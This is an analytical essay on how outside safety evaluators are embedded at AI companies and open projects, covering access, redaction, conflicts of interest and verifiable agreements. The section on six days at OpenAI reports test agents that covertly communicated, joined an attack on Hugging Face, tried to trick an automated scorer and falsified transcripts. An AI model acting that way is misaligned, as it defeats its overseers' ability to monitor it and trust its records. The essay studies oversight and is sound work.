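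AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose how much access they had. They also want each company to host several evaluation organisations, which should be free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They would exclude any evaluator that an AI company owns or governs, or that does other significant business with one.

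OpenAI set out its own view four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a scheme built on "safety claims", specific assertions about a model that can be tested against evidence. A "safety case" combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether the training rewards deception. OpenAI wanted companies to have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and to be able to ask for information to be removed from a report.

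Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, is also based on verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Apollo warned that the exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. So by the end of September the two sides broadly agreed on the method, but had not yet settled how much access evaluators would get or who would control the results.

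On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The two not yet introduced are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts at tasks.

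| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anybody would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the run; the two have provisionally agreed on a later test of OpenAI's monitoring |
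| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks from early December; one public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published lessons |

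Goodfire's agreement differs most from the others. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a funder should probably still count Goodfire's work as help with safety engineering and look to the other three for outside judgement.

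Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

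The critics are right that the pilot breaks Altman's promise. Assessors can speak only to approved staff, an odd restriction for an employee, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. The programme can still be worth joining, since Apollo had only three days with a near-final Astra and now has a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, welcoming the pilot while insisting that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

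### Scope, questions and access

The first public quarrel, over scope, came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

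OpenAI had announced that Apollo would first get "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. Both words leave the choice to whoever selects the material, so Chen and Meinke could each believe they were describing the same agreement. Chen's word "initial" also suggests that more access might follow. But Apollo needs to know how much, because one of the claims it is supposed to test is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.

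Suppose there is a 20% chance that some part of a model's training creates this incentive, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. An assessor who examines one part perfectly and finds nothing should lower the estimate only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, whereas finding a fault there would disprove the claim. Narrow access can therefore reveal a fault but provides little evidence that there is none, so a company that wants credit for a clean result has its own reason to grant broader access.

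The November agreements define scope in three ways. Apollo's covers a set of claims, so readers know exactly what the assessment is meant to establish, but Apollo needs access to everything that bears on those claims. METR's covers a particular training run. Both sides can easily tell whether METR has the access it needs, though its conclusions may not apply to other runs. Transluce is assessing a procedure, OpenAI's internal tests. Its findings could remain useful for later models that go through the same tests, but would give only indirect evidence about whether any particular model is safe. A partner that defines scope by claims should attach a list of the runs, checkpoints and records it will see, to prevent later disputes about which material is relevant.

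The organisation also has to agree with the project on who chooses the questions. A project knows where its problems are likely to be, but it can steer an assessor towards its strengths. METR's arrangement is a decent compromise, since OpenAI chose the run and METR decides what to look for in it. Another option is to agree on a list of questions and reserve a fixed share of the time, perhaps a quarter, for whatever the assessor thinks the list missed.

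Access can start wide, with exceptions for particular secrets, or start narrow and grow on request. An employee's access is often closer to the first kind, and the November agreements follow the second. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should ask for this publication term. It has no downside for the company unless the company refuses something important, in which case the public ought to know.

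Conversations with staff are the hardest kind of access to replace. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI pre-approves some employees to speak to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. A company has reasons for this rule, since staff may reveal trade secrets or be wrong. But the rule is most likely to deter employees whose concerns managers have not wanted to hear. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to talk to employees it hasn't pre-approved, but this helps only when assessors already know whom to ask for. A better rule would let any employee talk to the assessor in confidence and restrict what the assessor can publish.

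In an open project, most of these conversations happen on public mailing lists, so access mainly means getting the developers' time. A vague scope is still a danger, as SIAI's grant to OpenCog showed.

### Payment, conflicts and security

Evaluators disagree about whether to take a company's money. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and a workspace. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into a normal industry in which assessors get fair pay. Apollo will not accept fees that depend on the result, or any grants or investments from companies it expects to evaluate.

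Payment may bias an assessor, because one who needs next year's contract has a reason to soften criticism. Unpaid work avoids this but is hard to sustain. A nonprofit can perhaps donate six weeks, but continuous assessment with quarterly reports needs permanent staff. Funding from a foundation or government with no stake in the company would be better than either, if it is available. The problem mostly does not arise with a small open project, which cannot afford to pay.

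People have conflicts of interest too. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the team that evaluates it. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, during which a person who has worked for one side may not take certain roles with the other. A cooling-off period can stop an assessor from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, but it can also keep out useful people. A strict rule would prevent Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, from assessing Anthropic, although few outsiders know the company better. The sensible compromise is probably a long wait for assessors who want to join the company and a shorter one, with full disclosure, for employees who become assessors. In each case the wait should be longest for people who would judge their own former work.

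OpenAI must also approve every member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It needs some check of this kind before letting outsiders read its training records. But a company might treat a record of criticism as a conflict of interest, so the agreement should limit refusals to stated grounds, require them in writing and allow the organisation to publish how many there were.

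Security raises a similar difficulty. Embedded assessors work on the company's premises and devices, so they are less likely to leak its models or secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts this as an advantage of embedding, because a company can safely show more to people inside its own building. But the company also controls the machines the assessors use to write their notes. An assessor could reasonably ask to keep draft conclusions on its own encrypted computer and leave the confidential evidence on site. Apollo's norms give a company some reason to agree, because Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy.

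### Redaction, attestation and publication

The November agreements look better when compared with earlier contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish research for non-commercial purposes, but only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Their findings counted as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract terms did too, so testers could not tell readers what they had agreed to leave out. The definition of a non-public model also covered unreleased snapshots, so results from a near-final version might remain confidential after the finished model came out.

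A year later, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. Because of it, the public learned within weeks that Apollo was unhappy with its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already judged that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Signing such an agreement is much easier to defend when the organisation can say openly that the terms fall short.

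OpenAI can still ask for redactions. In Apollo's case, it may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove material just because it is unfavourable. This distinction can be difficult to apply because the evidence for an embarrassing finding is usually confidential. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce may report any that meaningfully affected its own. An organisation could also ask for a neutral reader with access to the full text to confirm that each redaction was necessary.

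Under the attestation term, Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The term would work better if OpenAI had a deadline by which it had to confirm the fact, deny it or give a reason for doing neither.

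Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Outsiders are least able to discover the dangers of these models, and risks inside the company were a large part of the argument for embedding evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. A stronger agreement would let the assessor publish its overall conclusion about such a model immediately, without technical detail, and publish the rest when the company releases or retires the model.

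Companies also want time to fix a fault before anyone describes it in public. This is reasonable when the report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, but much less so when the finding is that the company ignored its own rules, since attackers can't use that information. The two sides should agree on a fixed date when the delay ends, whether or not the repair is finished. Otherwise the company could prevent publication by delaying the repair.

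### Disputes, length and exit

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Paul Christiano was due to serve on the committee, and its members may well be willing to overrule the company's managers, but they belong to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. An outside arbitrator would be more neutral but slower and more expensive, and a two-week dispute would use up a third of a six-week pilot. A simple remedy is to exclude time spent on access disputes from the six weeks.

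Short agreements suit partners who don't yet trust each other, because neither loses much if the other behaves badly. But they also leave the assessor hoping for another agreement, which puts pressure on it to please the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI may decide how much access to give Transluce for that assessment just after reading its report on the current one. An organisation can reduce this pressure by settling the terms of renewal before it delivers its report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, which would largely remove the problem but make the assessor depend on the company more closely and for longer.

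Either side should be able to leave early. The organisation's rights to publish and to explain the departure have to survive the end of the agreement. Otherwise, a company could suppress an awkward finding by cancelling. Confidentiality should also have a time limit. Under one of the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, it lapses two years after disclosure for everything except trade secrets.

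### A draft agreement for a small open project

A partnership with a project like OpenCog needs far less paperwork. The safety organisation can already read the code and publish what it finds, so the partnership does not need terms on redaction, staff approval or on-site computers. Attestation matters only for things the developers have not published, such as abandoned experiments, which they can describe on the mailing list.

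The main new term lets the safety organisation ask an open project to delay a release. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can restrict access to it, but an open project can't do this with anything it has already published. OpenAI noted that after releasing its open-weight models it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access, even if attackers retrained the models to cause harm. During a delay, the developers must keep the risky part private, which conflicts with their reasons for being open. It also creates a small group with a secret, which Goertzel and Pitt distrusted. The draft therefore requires every delay to be announced publicly and to have an end date.

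If outsiders could build the same component from published code in three months, holding it back would gain about three months at most. The agreement also binds only the people who sign it. For both reasons, the trigger has to come early, while the important pieces are still unpublished.

The other additions come from SIAI's experience. The draft rules out paying for general engineering, provides for some of the developers' time and forbids honorary titles. The periods and hours are starting points for negotiation.

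**Agreement between a safety organisation and the maintainers of an open AGI project**

1. The organisation will look for ways in which the system could cause serious harm. The maintainers sign as the people who control the main version of the code.
2. The organisation will not fund or carry out work whose main effect is to make the system more capable. It may supply an engineer to make safety changes.
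3. Both sides will publish a list of safety questions and revise it every six months. The organisation may spend a quarter of its time on questions outside the list.
4. The maintainers will spend four hours a month answering the organisation's questions, including questions about unpublished data and abandoned designs.
5. Neither side will pay the other. The organisation will publish its sources of funding, and its reviewers will have no financial stake in the project or its rivals.
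6. The organisation may publish its findings without approval, after giving the maintainers a week to point out errors. If a finding would help somebody cause harm, it will report the finding privately and wait up to 90 days for a repair.
7. The maintainers will answer each finding within 30 days. They will keep a public log of the findings and their answers, adding private reports once the organisation has published them.
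8. The maintainers will give 30 days' notice before publishing any component that lets the system change its own code without human approval, or any model that might substantially help an attacker. They will keep the material private during that time.
9. If the organisation gives them written evidence of serious danger, the maintainers will hold the release for 90 days. They may extend the hold by majority vote. They will announce each hold, its general reason and its end date.
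10. An outsider whom both sides have chosen before signing will settle disputes within 14 days. Any material in dispute will stay private until then.
11. Neither side will describe this agreement as an endorsement, or give the other's staff a title without a matching job.
12. The agreement will be public and will last one year. Either side may leave with 30 days' notice and publish its reasons. Clause 6 and any hold already in force will continue to apply.

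## Checking that both sides keep the agreement

An agreement is worth little if neither side can tell when the other breaks it. Some clauses of the draft agreement are easy to check. The maintainers promise to answer each finding within 30 days, and anybody can compare the dates of the finding and the answer in the public log. But the organisation promises not to fund work "whose main effect" is to make the system more capable, and people could argue for years about what the main effect of a piece of work is.

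### From promise to evidence

The partners can make the agreement checkable in three steps. First, they rewrite each promise as a claim that could turn out to be false, usually by specifying a person, an action, an amount and a date. Second, they name the evidence that would look different if the claim were false. Third, they decide who sees that evidence and what everyone else learns.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking much the same questions about any statement about an AI system: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what shows that the test supports the claim. People tend to skip the last question. For example, a developer who cites passing software tests as proof that a system is harmless has shown only that the code works. OpenAI also thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test was designed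 to examine.

Here is how four promises from the draft agreement might come out.

| Promise | Claim that could be false | Evidence | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainers will answer findings | Every finding has a dated answer no more than 30 days later | The public log, and the organisation's copy of what it sent | Anyone |
| The maintainers will hold a risky release | No maintainer has published any part of the named component before the end date | The project's code and the maintainers' other public accounts | Anyone |
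| The maintainers will spend four hours a month on questions | Each month's timesheet shows four hours, and both sides have signed it | The timesheet | Both sides, who publish the total |
| The organisation will not pay for capability work | Every change by its engineer cites a safety finding, and the arbitrator accepts the reason in ten changes picked at random | The history of the code | Anyone, though the arbitrator decides |

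The claim in the bottom row is narrower than the promise. An engineer could cite a genuine safety finding and still make the system much faster, which would break the promise without making the claim false. Some gap is unavoidable, but it is better for the partners to see it before they sign.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk of verification and auditing is premature. She writes that what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" for anybody to verify or disprove cleanly. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may just have learned to pass the tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate the open questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking creatively for evidence. They would then publish as much of that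 evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the evaluators too.

This is a strong objection to checking a claim like "our model is safe". It is much weaker against checking a promise like "we will answer within 30 days", which needs no new science. A partnership agreement should therefore consist mostly of promises about what people will do, and leave the question of whether the system is dangerous to open-ended research. The draft agreement leaves some room for that research by letting the organisation spend a quarter of its time on questions outside the agreed list. If a project does make a safety claim that is too vague to test, the organisation can at least report that.

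Access does not solve the problem by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Even an evaluator with a desk in the building and a staff badge has evidence only when she has seen something that would have looked different if the company's claim were false.

### What a public repository proves

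An open project is easier to check because its public code repository already records the developers' work. Most such projects use Git, a tool that saves each change as a "commit". Git calculates each commit's identifier from the contents of the files, the author's name, the date and the identifier of the commit before it. Altering an old commit changes its identifier and all the later ones, so anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can see the mismatch. This makes the history good evidence of what the developers changed and in what order.

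The Git history is weaker evidence of who made a change and when, because Git accepts whatever name and date the author's computer supplies. Developers can show that they made a commit by signing it with a private digital key. An outsider who copies the repository every night can prove that a commit existed by a certain date. A safety organisation should make these copies anyway, since they cost almost nothing and maintainers can delete a repository or replace its history.

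A genuine record can still belong to a malicious project. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes a self-spreading attack through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The harmful software had "perfectly valid provenance", meaning that the record of where it came from was in order.

The larger gaps are in what never enters the repository. A maintainer may be running a private copy that contains the component the partners agreed to hold back. Someone may have trained a model and kept the weights. Even if the repository contains the training code, it won't show how many chips ran it or for how long. Partners can see an author's reasons for a change only if the author writes them down honestly.

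### Working through one promise

Suppose OpenCog's maintainers promise "no training run above a set size without review". They could keep this promise and still do nearly anything, because it doesn't define a run, a size or a review. A version that could be false might read:

*From 1 January 2027, no maintainer, and nobody using the project's money or hardware, will train a model with more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total until two named reviewers have published a dated review.*

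The words "in total" include any earlier training that the model builds on. Without those words, somebody could train a large model in five stages, each just below the limit. The limit is only an example.

The organisation can estimate the size of a training run from the model and its training text, or from the hardware. Training a standard language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 2 billion weights and 500 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is within the limit. For the hardware estimate, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs at 40% of that rate, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The limit is then about 7,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $17,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

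The two estimates should agree. The model in the example should have used about 4,200 chip-hours, so if the project's bills show 9,000, either somebody trained something else as well or the chips ran at less than half the assumed efficiency. The training logs record the speed, so they should show which explanation is right. This ordinary bookkeeping catches honest mistakes as well as broken promises.

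Hyperon, OpenCog's current version, also uses logic systems and evolutionary learning, and the 6*ND* formula doesn't apply to them. Its maintainers would do better to set the limit in chip-hours from the start.

How far a clean result should reassure anybody depends on the chance that the check would have caught a breach. Call this chance *d*. If the partners think beforehand that there is a 20% chance of a breach, and the check never raises a false alarm, then a clean result lowers their estimate to

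0.2(1 − *d*)/(1 − 0.2*d*)

The values of *d* in the table are guesses. Each row adds its evidence to the rows above.

| Evidence | Who sees it | *d* | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public repository | Anyone | 0.1 | 18% |
| Bills and training logs from the maintainers | The safety organisation | 0.5 | 11% |
| Usage records straight from the company that rents out the chips | The safety organisation | 0.8 | 5% |
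| Confidential interviews with everyone who can start a run | The safety organisation | 0.9 | 2% |

If these guesses are right, reading the code hardly helps, and most of the reassurance comes from the bills and usage records, which open projects don't usually publish. The maintainers may not want strangers to see their accounts, but the organisation could publish the total chip-hours, the size of the largest run and whether the bills matched the logs.

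Even the bottom row may be too optimistic. A maintainer could privately pay the $17,000 to rent the chips, and the organisation would see records only for the accounts it knew about. The claim also doesn't cover a stranger who copies the code and trains a larger model elsewhere, and the organisation shouldn't let anybody think it does.

### Levels of assurance for a closed company

An assessor at a closed company has no public repository and sees mostly what the company provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an assessment can establish. In the table, black-box access means sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs, white-box access means being able to inspect its inner workings, and gray-box access lies between the two. The dates in the right-hand column are estimates from January 2026, and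 those for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | What assessors can use | What they can hope to find | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its reasoning traces, the company's written statements | Glaring faults in one system | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across the company | Honest errors, including differences between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
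| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Undisclosed training, and important changes as they happen | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of the hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception by the company | Perhaps late 2027 |

The difference between error and deception matters most. At levels 1 and 2, assessors can find a company's mistakes, but they rely on it not to lie to them. At level 4, they assume it might lie. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power, and call the confidence that level 4 provides "treaty-grade".

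An assessor would check a promise about training runs differently at each level. At level 1, the assessor relies on the company's own account of how it trained the model. At level 2, the assessor can compare this account with records of how the company divided its computing power. Level 3 adds "proof of training", a cryptographic record of the computing that went into a model, and automatic detection of undisclosed runs.

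Brundage and colleagues want assessors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company's public model may be well controlled while a riskier one runs internally. The finding may go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also defend its public product well but leave its training systems exposed, so a thief could steal the weights and run them without safeguards. The danger from combining components is probably the most serious one for Hyperon, since the framework exists to let very different methods work together.

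Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and they would get some of the work if companies adopted the scheme. They also know better than most people what a company will and won't show a visitor. The levels are still useful for checking a partner's publicity. Apollo's current pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, is as long as a level 2 assessment, but a company that lets assessors see only selected models has not given them everything level 2 requires.

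An open project can be at different levels on this scale for different claims. Anyone who downloads OpenCog has white-box access to the published system, which a company would not give until level 3. But they have to take the developers' word about private copies and computing power, as at level 1. The organisation should therefore state a level for each claim it has checked, rather than one for the whole project.

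### Six days at OpenAI

Two cases from 2026 show what such checks achieve. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited three people from safety organisations to investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

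The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had worked out how to communicate with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so an assessor should prefer records that the system under investigation can't alter.

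OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. Afterwards, the investigators wrote a private report questioning how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. Sharing a draft that lists what is missing is a good technique for any assessor. The project can then provide the missing material before publication, and has a reason to, because otherwise the list will appear in the final version.

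The investigation still had narrow limits. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The dates were also fixed, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had said in a public talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. The public therefore got a detailed account of what the agents did, but no independent assessment of whether OpenAI could stop them from doing it again.

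The amount of material was another difficulty. To read every transcript on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read more than seventy a day, and the transcripts were extremely long. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in the public report, down from more than a hundred in the private one, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the top of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a serious one.

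METR relies on good relations with companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident. They wrote that this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their main conclusions. Readers can't tell how large the effect was. An agreement could reduce it by making an outside investigation automatic after any serious incident, so that investigators wouldn't need the company's invitation.

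If something similar happened at a small open project, the organisation wouldn't need permission to publish, but it might have nothing to investigate. OpenAI had kept over a thousand complete transcripts, while a volunteer who runs an experimental agent on a home computer may keep none. The maintainers of an open project should therefore agree to keep full records of any agent with internet access for at least six months, somewhere the agent can't change them.

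### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's other large assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much more time for this assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Again METR took no payment, but used the company's models for free.

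METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

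Much of this caution was lost in news coverage. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as around twice that of a year ago but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Although an organisation can't control headlines, it can state the range in the same sentence as the estimate.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant acceleration from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading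 indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An outsider would have struggled to check the public sentence, even though it contained a number, because a measurement that might be 1.3 or 3 can't show whether a company has passed 2. Any agreement with a numerical threshold needs an agreed way of measuring it and a rule for handling uncertainty. For example, the partners could decide that the project has crossed the threshold once the assessor thinks there is a one in four chance that it has. Under that rule, Anthropic's private doubts would have mattered more than its central estimate.

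The case also shows why an assessor should see both versions of a document. Anthropic had already let an assessor do so for an earlier report on sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Someone who read only the public report in August would have found nothing wrong with it.

Good access does not seem to have made METR uncritical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). That report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk,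 in part because of its small sample and the phrasing of its questions.

But METR didn't publish its view of the July models until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it would have made in 32 weeks before. The partners should agree on a date for at least a preliminary judgement, so that any warning arrives while there is still time to act on it.

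The most serious limit was redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

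Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, because publishing a company's most productive research methods might well speed up its rivals, which is one of the harms a safety organisation is supposed to avoid. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered.

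By Cotra's standard, the Anthropic assessment did worse than the investigation at OpenAI. She thinks a careful reader of the OpenAI report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do that for the evidence on research speed, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The best remedy is probably to show the full evidence to a second team and let it publish its own estimate. If the two teams agreed, readers would have some reason to trust a conclusion they can't check.

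Anyone could attempt a similar assessment of OpenCog from public data, by counting commits and contributors and running each version of the system on the same tests, and nobody could redact the result. But volunteers don't usually record their hours, or which parts of their code an AI wrote, so an outsider could measure a change in pace but not explain it. The maintainers could fill the second of these gaps by asking contributors to label AI-written commits.

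### Checking the safety organisation

Projects need to check their partners too. A safety organisation that works with several companies collects secrets that each company wants to keep from the others. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a single study, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A thief who broke into METR might learn something about all four.

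METR sorts company data by sensitivity. Published results are the least sensitive, followed by unpublished work on public models. The next class covers the outputs of private models and the keys that give access to them, and the most sensitive class covers secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Only selected staff are supposed to have access to the two most sensitive classes.

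METR (2026) describes two attacks that tested this system. In March, a flaw in a researcher's application left it open to the internet, and attackers stole a key to public models. Over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use a lot of computing, and partly because it got the credits for free, so it received no bill and no budget ran out. The damage went no further because the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

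In early May, hackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to leading models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some data from private models had got into it. An independent security researcher found the fault and told METR, which took the service down and paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never discovered the fault.

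The procedure for checking a project's promises also works for a safety organisation's. For example, a claim that METR keeps all private-model data away from its public systems can be tested, and it was false for a time in May. METR's own monitoring did not catch this, but METR disclosed it publicly. It had also alerted the company whose credits the thieves used in March, and an outside security firm confirmed METR's findings about that theft. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

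A partner should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on this sort of honesty. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls on a particular date. A Type II certificate would cover how well the controls worked over several months, which is closer to what a company needs to know. The partners could also have an outside firm read the log of who opened the project's files and tell both sides whether anyone not on the approved list appears in it.

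The organisation also has secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have to keep some of their tests hidden. If a project sees the questions, it can train on them, perhaps unintentionally, and a good score then means very little. Keeping tests hidden is awkward with an open project, where the developers expect to see everything.

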